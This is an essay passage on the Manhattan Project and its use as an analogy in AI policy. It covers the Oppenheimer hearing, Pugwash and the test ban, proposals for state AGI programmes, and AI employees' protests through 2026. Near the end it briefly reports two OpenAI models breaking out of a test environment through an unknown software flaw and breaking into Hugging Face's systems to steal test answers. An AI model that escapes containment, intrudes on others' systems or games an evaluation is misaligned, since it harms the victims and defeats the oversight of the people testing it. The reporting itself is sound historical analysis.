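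A three-man board held the hearing behind closed doors in April and May 1954. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, and the board studied files his lawyers could not see. Groves testified that he did not think Oppenheimer was disloyal but would not clear him under the 1946 Act. The Act required the Commission to consider a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", a phrase Congress had added during the Gouzenko scare. Teller said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. Bush told the board it seemed to be trying a man for holding strong opinions.

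The board voted two to one to find Oppenheimer loyal but advise against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners agreed on 29 June by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, rather than his advice about the bomb. Those defects included lies he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach from a Soviet contact. He had admitted lying, so the case against him had some basis. But the government had known about those lies for a decade and had kept asking for his advice. His contract as a consultant was due to expire the day after the commissioners' vote, and the Commission could have ended his influence by no longer consulting him.

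In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules and treated Oppenheimer unfairly. The reversal corrected the record, but Oppenheimer had died in 1967 and the government had already lost his advice.

A clearance gave a scientist access to secret facts and to officials, but the government could withdraw it. Advisers who lost an argument could not take the secret evidence to the public, and they could no longer see it themselves if they lost their clearance. Oppenheimer's hearing also gave other advisers reason to fear that the government might later treat unwelcome advice as evidence of bad character. Some continued to advise the government, including Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee, and Bethe, who had testified for Oppenheimer. Scientists outside the government could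 speak more freely but still faced legal risk. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilárd under a law against private diplomacy for publishing an open letter to Stalin in the *Bulletin*.

### Pugwash and the test ban

In March 1954, a month before the hearing, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died that September. People far from any war could now understand the danger of testing, and scientists could discuss it using fallout measurements without relying on bomb secrets.

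In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto that called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. Its eleven signatories included Einstein, Joliot-Curie and Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born businessman, paid for the conference. Szilárd and Rabinowitch came, as did Skobeltsyn, the physicist who had advised Gromyko's delegation in 1946. The meetings continued under the name Pugwash and gave Western and Soviet scientists a way to test ideas without committing their governments, although the Soviet participants could attend only with official approval.

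Scientists also campaigned in public. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Others worked through official channels. Eisenhower had appointed a science adviser and a new advisory committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and they told him that it might be possible to verify a test ban. American, Soviet and other experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed on the outline of a worldwide detection network. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

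Scientists were on both sides of this argument too. Teller and Lawrence told Eisenhower in 1957 that more tests would produce bombs with little fallout. Teller's allies later calculated that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which made cheating look easier. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union.

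At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested that sealed automatic instruments could do some of the work of inspectors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three of these automatic stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections. The two governments never agreed on a number, so the treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each country could use its own instruments to check the others, much as Fermi and Rabi had suggested for the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

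The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, an essay by the political scientist John Mark Hansen, credits the scientists with successful campaigns for test bans, non-proliferation and arms control, and with fostering a system that helped prevent any further use of nuclear weapons in war. The evidence supports the smaller claim that scientists supplied the methods of detection, warned people about fallout and carried at least one proposal into the negotiations. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, voters in many countries were worried about radioactive strontium in children's milk, and both superpowers had just finished large test series and could continue underground. It is difficult to show that Pugwash made the difference, particularly since the treaty did not include the sealed instruments.

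The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

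## 2015 to 2026: how the Manhattan Project came into arguments about AI

Writers on AI took up the Manhattan Project in 2015, when few people outside the field expected machines to match human ability soon. Grace's study of Szilárd appeared that year. In December, days after OpenAI's founders announced the laboratory, Alexander (2015) published *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on whether AI researchers should share their work. Szilárd and Joliot-Curie had disagreed over much the same question in 1939. Alexander drew on the Wells novel that Szilárd had read, and imagined that the elites of the 1910s and 1920s had taken its atomic bombs seriously. He asked what might happen when one country got the weapon first and became unbeatable in battle.

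Longer historical studies followed, including those by Zaidi and Dafoe and by Ord. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. They modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. That July the film *Oppenheimer* brought the comparison into the general press. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Can we become wisdom the preserver of worlds* (2023), which marked the film's opening, discussed self-created dangers and pointed out that nobody had conceived AI primarily as a weapon.

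### The comparison becomes official

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on trade and security, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved. The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders. Suppliers must fill orders with this rating before any others.

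The commissioners said little about what the programme would cost or how it would work. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the Commission had offered no specific investment strategy. They quoted one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the software company Palantir, as saying that "China is racing towards AGI".

Energy Secretary Chris Wright went further on 28 February 2025, during a visit to Oak Ridge. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), the visit launched a working session for more than 1,000 of the department's scientists and OpenAI employees. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* quotes Wright as saying it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race". The Army built its plants at Oak Ridge after Germany had decided not to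 expand its own programme, so the race Wright recalled was mostly one-sided.

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 24 November, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform from its supercomputers and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least twenty problems for the platform, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate it on one of them.

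The Genesis Mission's structure has little in common with that of the Manhattan Project, whose reputation for speed and scale Trump borrowed. The AI companies stay in private hands and can join by invitation as partners. Officials are supposed to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries. The mission's funding depends on Congress, whereas the Army hid the bomb's budget from nearly every member of Congress until the war was over.

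Wright, the commissioners and Trump's advisers used the name "Manhattan Project" for quite different things, and other writers do too. Some offer the project as a model to copy, so they need to show that it worked and that the reasons still apply. Others use it to predict what governments will do about AI, so they need to identify a cause that operates now as it did in 1942. Still others use it to raise questions, such as whether a rival is really racing or who decides on the technology's use, which can be worth asking even if the answers turn out to be different for AI.

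### Copying the project

Some of the best arguments for a state project come from people who oppose one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the world should build the capacity to halt frontier AI development, and eventually halt it. But they think a US national project would have advantages over lightly regulated companies, because a single authority could impose safeguards and dangerous abilities would spread less widely. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low under a national project and high under light regulation. A national project might also end the commercial race that gives American labs a reason to hurry.

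The wartime record supports part of this case. The government could pursue several ways of separating uranium at once, a gamble no company would have taken. It could also bring scarce physicists together and give them whatever materials they needed.

But the Army's main contribution was building factories that did not yet exist. AI companies already have data centres, staff and paying customers, so a state project would add less. It might get them chips and electricity sooner, which is the purpose of the DX rating. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, also doubts the economic case. It argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

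The goal is also much less clear than the Manhattan Project's. Groves's engineers had to produce an explosion, and in July 1945 everyone at the test could see that they had succeeded. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different standards, because a system could match most people at everything and still fall far short of the best mathematician. Officials running a crash programme would need to know which one they were paying for.

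Concentration may not prevent leaks either. Hatz summarises Ord as arguing that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals about as quickly as they did in the 1940s. The leading team would then have little time to work on safety before others caught up. This counts against any plan to race ahead and use the lead to make the technology safe.

Barnett and Scher worry more about war than about leaks. They rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium under light regulation, and they think both approaches carry a high risk of people losing control of the AI. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a Manhattan Project approach could backfire, according to a *Fortune* article quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news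 site. Hendrycks and colleagues instead proposed a form of deterrence in which each power knows that rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure if it tried to dominate them. A government that publicly announced a race for AI supremacy would show its rivals what to attack, a problem Groves never faced because Germany and Japan did not know what was at Oak Ridge.

### Predicting a state takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the national security state would take over AI research and the largest data centres. He expected spending, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each to grow about a hundredfold, which he thought would be enough to automate all mental work and make AI essential to military competition. He insisted that his main claim was descriptive: building superintelligence would not look like running a San Francisco start-up,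 "whether we like it or not".

A reply published that summer, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, found all of these premises plausible but rejected the conclusion. The history partly supports the reply. The Army took over the project in 1942 because the work needed an industry that the civilian research agency could not build, and because only the government had a use for a bomb. AI companies can raise private money and sell their products to millions of people, so a government can buy what it wants without running the laboratories. At the end of 2026, the leading American labs were still private companies.

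Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true in another way. Barnett and Scher also expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they have seen no credible account of how light regulation could last. But a government can be deeply involved without owning anything. The forecast would be easier to test if Aschenbrenner had specified what would count as a takeover.

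Forecasts of this kind also tend to become recommendations. An adviser who believes a state project is coming anyway may help design it without ever asking whether it is a good idea. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, warned AI researchers against using this reasoning to justify joining a race.

### Racing a rival who isn't there

Belfield's essay, *Are you really in a race?*, paired the Manhattan Project with the "missile gap". In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a secret report to Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence expected them to have several hundred of these missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, spent seventy-hour weeks studying how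 to deter a surprise attack, and did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect.

In June 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that he and his colleagues had worked conscientiously on the wrong problem and made the world less safe. Belfield had heard people concerned about AI make the same remark about pensions, and he feared that they would repeat Ellsberg's mistake with China.

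One reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, since in 1939 a German bomb was a real possibility and ignoring it could have led to Nazi domination. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that the physicists were arguably right to begin. Another reader pointed out that two chosen cases could not show that countries usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield's own essay mentioned that the United States had expected the Soviet Union to take longer to get an atomic bomb than it did. He replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale that a machine learning researcher who knew little history might remember at the right moment.

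Within those limits the essay is useful. Belfield proposed practical ways to check for a race, such as tracking who buys computing power, how much governments spend and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. These checks could test a statement like Helberg's. Chinese developers compete with American ones, and their best models are only months behind, but that does not show that the Chinese government is running a crash programme for AGI. A close commercial race may be dangerous enough without one. Stafford and colleagues, whose model of technology races Hatz describes, found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. They also found that safety work can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

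But checking whether a race exists is of little use if nobody will act on the answer. The Manhattan Project's leaders learned in late 1944 that Germany was far behind, but continued the project. Belfield conceded that the United States did not slow its missile programme after the 1961 estimate either. In both cases the government had already committed money and reputations when the good news came. A lab or government that wanted to avoid a mistaken race would have to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop, and who outside the programme would see that evidence.

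Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* goes further and treats the whole project as a warning about secrecy and national rivalry. It argues that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the project gathered momentum. That is true, but the physicists did not know it, and the essay gives no rule for acting on poor information about a possible rival. Its stronger point is that scientists have warned about AI publicly, while the warnings of 1945 stayed in secret files, so today's governments cannot claim they weren't warned.

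### How much power builders have

Posner (2026) compared the alarm of today's AI developers with that of the wartime physicists in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, published in August. Posner, who teaches business ethics at New York University, wrote that the physicists "felt impotent" because they lacked the authority to limit how others used their work. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), published on 4 December, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It argues that scientists have considerable "influence and agency", and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility.

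Each of these views is right about a different stage. The bomb's builders had the most influence early on, when Oliphant could help turn a neglected report into a national programme and the project could not have replaced its best physicists, but very little over the decision to use the bomb. If this is right, their responsibility lay mainly in choosing to start and to keep going, because officials could ignore them by the time they protested. An AI researcher determined not to "repeat the nuclear weapons story" worried in Scientific American that colleagues were too detached from the effects of their work.

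Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis take the bleakest view in their report *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*. They studied the failures of Szilárd and Bohr, both of whom could reach powerful people, and concluded that prestige, expertise and good arguments are not enough to affect decisions reliably, and that only the people who make the decisions can do so.

This is too strong as a general rule. Bard had a seat on the Interim Committee and was no more successful than Szilárd. A few months later, scientists who held no office helped defeat the May–Johnson bill. They succeeded because Congress was divided and they could speak in public, whereas in July 1945 the officials largely agreed and the scientists had to work in secret. Bohr and Szilárd were also attempting something very hard, and might have failed from inside the government too. A weaker version of the claim holds up well: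 experts who want influence need to know how and when the institution makes its decisions.

"Builders" can also mean either executives or researchers. At an AI company the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and no physicist in the Manhattan Project had comparable power. Most researchers are employees, as the physicists were, and since 2018 some have used letters, resignations and the press to influence their employers. An argument that executives are responsible does not automatically apply to a junior engineer, and executives cannot excuse themselves by arguing that the engineer is helpless.

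### Why they keep building

Many people at frontier AI labs think superintelligence could destroy civilisation, yet they keep working towards it. In *Why would anyone build it?* (November 2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita looked for an explanation in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. He collected the reasons scientists gave or acted on, and found several "eerily similar" to what AI developers say now.

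One reason was that discovery seemed inevitable. Oppenheimer said that scientists find deep things because it is possible to find them, whether or not they are useful. If someone is bound to build the bomb, or superintelligence, a single person's refusal looks pointless. Another reason was fear of the enemy. Frisch and Peierls warned in their 1940 memorandum that the bomb would probably kill many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They still wanted one, because Germany might be building it and the only effective answer was the threat of a similar weapon. James Chadwick realised in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable and began taking sleeping pills. He kept working on it, and was still taking the pills 28 years later.

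Tallarita also points to national prestige and disbelief. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think this likely. Tallarita admits to a similar failure of imagination. In 2015 he read a book about the dangers of superintelligence, and he has worried his friends about it ever since, but he has not meaningfully changed his life.

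Some of these reasons explain more than others. Prestige explains why governments want bombs better than it explains why physicists build them. Fear of Germany explains why people joined, but not why almost everyone stayed after the fear had gone. The argument from inevitability confuses a discovery with a product. Once chemists had found fission, nobody could hide it for long, but a bomb still took factories and a government willing to pay for them. German physicists knew about fission as early as anyone and did not build a bomb. Superintelligence also needs years of deliberate investment, so even if someone will build it eventually, people can still affect when it is built and under what safeguards.

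Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, people are extremely likely to build it. The history of a weapon that scientists built is weak evidence for that, because it leaves out the projects that stopped. Belfield's essay gives an example of one that did. In 1969 President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons, even though the country knew how to make them, and the government destroyed its stocks. But the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were cheating and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

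Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asked much the same question in a 2026 manifesto. He could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". Platformer observed that the policies he proposed in it closely matched Meta's commercial interests. The profit motive, which the wartime physicists mostly lacked, makes stopping harder because a company that pauses loses customers to its competitors.

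### What the critics and a review of 43 studies found

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of other analogies for AI and is misdirecting policy. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article objecting that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Governments guard their bombs, whereas AI companies sell access to their models or publish the weights, and much of the harm would come later from outsiders who misuse the models.

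This objection seriously weakens the Manhattan Project as a model to copy. Wartime secrecy and military custody suited a weapon with one owner, but they would be hard to reconcile with a product that makes money through wide use. Gibbons still finds some value in the comparison. The US President alone can order a nuclear launch, and many Americans are uncomfortable with that. The head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that could harm millions of people, though more slowly and less directly.

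Hatz defends the comparison on broader grounds. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English that combined AI with nuclear terms, then checked the reference lists of the works she chose. Each work had to focus mainly on AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She kept 43 works after excluding those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties or law to particular uses of AI.

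Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help writers describe a rivalry precisely. It shows which policies failed, such as Baruch's. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international ownership of the world's uranium. She also counts it as a lesson when a policy that worked for nuclear technology would not work for AI. For example, many scholars doubt that an IAEA for AI could monitor software, so some have studied controls on chips instead.

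Hatz's argument answers critics who think that listing differences is enough to dismiss the comparison. But if a good fit and a bad fit both count as lessons, the comparison can hardly fail, and the review cannot show that nuclear history is more instructive than the history of aviation or biotechnology. The selection rules also favour the comparison, because a scholar who found it useless and so drew no recommendations from it would not be among the 43. Hatz also did not test whether anyone who followed the recommendations got better results.

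The review also offers less support for the Manhattan Project as a precedent than readers might assume from its total of 43 works, many of which concern arms control treaties, inspection agencies or the safety of nuclear power stations. Hatz cites three works on the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, by Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe. More recent studies tend to look at later periods. Hatz suggests that AI may be changing so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history shifts before researchers finish studying it.

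The comparison is safest when used to raise questions. In 1942 some of the project's physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton recalled thinking that if the danger was real, "these bombs must never be made", and that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. His colleagues calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the work went on. The calculation was secret, so only people inside the project could check it. AI developers cannot do a similar calculation if, as Barnett and Scher think, the field has little or no understanding of how its systems work. But they can ask how sure they should be before they go ahead, and who should check their work.

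## 2018 to 2026: AI researchers' attempts to steer how their work is used

The Met Lab's petitioners could not tell the public that the bomb existed. Employees of AI companies seldom face that obstacle, and since 2018 they have protested through open letters, court filings and resignations. Their first large protest concerned Project Maven, a contract under which Google helped the US Department of Defense develop software that detects people and vehicles in drone footage.

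In April 2018, a few weeks after the press reported the contract, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly one in twenty employees, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June an executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In October Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military cloud contract.

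The protesters did not get everything they asked for. Google kept doing other work for the military, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. The employees had changed what Google would do, which was more than the Met Lab's scientists had managed, but they had not changed how the military would use AI.

### A revolt and a warning at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023, in a dispute over who should run the company. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four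 directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

The threat worked because nearly everyone made it together and another employer was ready to hire them. The Los Alamos physicists could also have left together, but nobody else could have offered them a bomb project. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, since the company was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They used their power to restore an executive, which weakened a non-profit board whose job was to put the public interest ahead of profit, so employees' influence over a company does not necessarily make its technology safer.

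In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about AI. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred people from criticising them over risks, to provide anonymous ways of reporting concerns, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed. Five of the signers still worked at the companies, and the four at OpenAI withheld their names. A few weeks earlier, after press reports, OpenAI had released most former employees from agreements not to disparage it. In 2025 California gave some AI employees legal protection as whistleblowers. The letter may have helped, but others were also campaigning for that protection.

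### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing military contract barred the Pentagon from using the company's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to telecomlive.in's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday in late February to allow unrestricted access or lose all its government contracts. The Pentagon also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an adversary spy on or sabotage military systems.

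A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters for how it fights. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argues against this position in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He says that legislators did not write surveillance law with AI in mind, so much of what AI now makes possible is legal, and that officials interpret the law for themselves. He points out that the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela.

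Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. The next day, a Friday, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said protected the same two limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even outside their military work, but later backed down. Anthropic sued in March.

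Some employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly supported both of Anthropic's limits. About 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. Researchers at Google and OpenAI also signed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. They told the court that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen of the signatories worked at Google DeepMind, and Dean signed too. Microsoft filed a separate brief, but Google did not. Judge Rita Lin later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

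Anthropic kept its limits because its executives were willing to defend them. The petition and brief supported a decision the executives had already made. In 1945, nobody who opposed the planned use of the bomb controlled anything the Army still needed. But Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own models, and the Pentagon could buy from its competitors.

### Turner's attempt to stop Google's contract

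Turner began his campaign after federal officers killed two people in January 2026. He wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies involved. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he thought it could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few of its leading researchers. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he then turned to the military contract that Google was negotiating and concentrated on persuading Dean.

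Dean was one of Google's first employees and co-led the work on Gemini, its main AI model. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought one person of this importance could achieve more than a large group, since Pichai could break up a group by offering a few senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. The others would then doubt that anyone was really going to leave. The leading physicists at Los Alamos had similar bargaining power but never used it to influence what was done with the bomb.

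Turner wrote a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It ruled out targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not under suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts. Google's cloud division, which sells those contracts, would have two seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Pichai could overrule the body, but the company's AI employees would learn that he had from a yearly report. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away.

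The two men had lunch on 17 March, and Dean did not take up the suggestion that he head the review body. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April he wrote to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They sent him to their subordinates, who said he would not hear back for months. Other senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

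On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed a contract for classified work. Shortly before, more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse all such contracts. Google did not announce the deal internally, and Turner learned of it from a chat group. He says the contract has no binding limits, only a statement that the military "should not" use the models in certain ways.

Turner also tried to recruit eminent scientists outside Google. At a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed to seek a statement from the association that had organised the conference. The audience supported the idea almost unanimously, and an official promised to poll the members. By Turner's account, the association never held the poll or issued a statement. One reason it gave him was that Anthropic had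 already refused to give in.

As Szilárd had in July 1945, Turner used official channels and lost weeks to managers who had no reason to hurry. Unlike Szilárd, he could publish his story, and he did so on 15 July 2026, after resigning. His account is detailed but one-sided. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave and did not try. But he infers this mainly from the lack of binding terms, and he did not hear what Dean said to Pichai.

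Turner has better evidence for a smaller effect, which is that his work may have delayed the contract without changing its terms in any way he could see. In March the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because of the Maven protest, and that the amicus brief had added to their concerns. Turner had recruited Dean and eight of the brief's eighteen DeepMind signers.

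### Google's case for signing

Hassabis told employees that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. He also said that the company's principles had not changed, and that it still asked whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. But in February 2025 he had helped write the announcement that removed Google's bans on weapons and surveillance and left managers to judge each project instead.

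The judgement can still lead to a refusal. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review, and he credits the company for that. But he objects that the same test cannot work for a classified contract covering every lawful use, because Google will not know what the uses are. Managers reassured staff that the military would get access only through an interface and would not receive the model itself. That reassurance is worth little if, as Turner suspects, the interface will run on servers inside a closed military network, where Google cannot see the requests.

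Hassabis had once wanted stronger safeguards. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* says he sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like this would happen. He later tried to give the laboratory a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis came to think that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that it was better to take part in the decisions himself. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressures as a board, with less transparency and more money at stake. Hassabis may have prevented a worse contract, but there is little sign of it, since Turner considers the one Google signed weaker than OpenAI's.

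Few people left over the contract. Besides himself, Turner knew of only René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reported in June that Mayrhofer had called the decision "unavoidable". Dean left Google in August, on the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the pledge, but admitted that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes other troubles at the laboratory that summer.

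### Why Maven ended differently

About 600 Google employees signed the 2026 letter on classified work, compared with about 4,000 for the Maven letter, even though the company had more than doubled in size. Some may have been afraid to sign, since Google had dismissed about fifty people in 2024 after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. But the number of signatures cannot fully explain the different outcomes, because even the Maven signers were a small minority of employees.

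The contract also mattered more to Google than Maven had. Executives told staff in 2018 that Maven was worth only about $9 million, so Google could end a damaging argument by cancelling it and lose little revenue. By 2026 the Pentagon was deciding which general-purpose models to use across its operations, and its treatment of Anthropic showed that a company that refused might lose much more than one contract. Google also faced federal antitrust cases, which Turner listed among the pressures on the company.

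Maven's purpose was easy to describe and oppose, while the 2026 contract covered any number of uses, most of which would be secret and many harmless, such as paperwork. The drone contract that Google declined supports this explanation, because its purpose was clear and the ethics review worked. Employees also had less time to organise in 2026. In 2018 they knew about Maven almost a year before the contract ran out, but in 2026 managers denied that a deal was likely, and the company then signed one without telling them.

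The Pentagon's pressure was probably the most important difference, but Anthropic faced more of it and still refused, so Google's leaders had a choice. In 2018 they had accepted their employees' demand when they had little to lose, and by 2026 they had removed the written rule that would have made signing look like a broken promise.

### A request to Washington

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. The signers warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" so that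 the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

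The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The site soon listed 1,171, and Notebookcheck counted 1,293 by that Thursday. The 1,171 included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and three co-founders in senior posts, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

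The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reproduces an estimate of the share of staff who signed, which used LinkedIn figures for the size of each company:

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The staff totals include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. But more than nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign a statement that their chief executive had signed and their company supported. Many may not have got round to it yet, since the count dates from the first evening.

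The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of them wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Mowshowitz thinks the wording was the strongest that so many senior people would accept. Nate Soares of MIRI called it soft-pedalling. He objected that "to realize AI's potential" was an odd way to introduce a technology that many experts think could destroy civilisation. He also said that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it at once. The AI Daily Brief summarised other complaints, including that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

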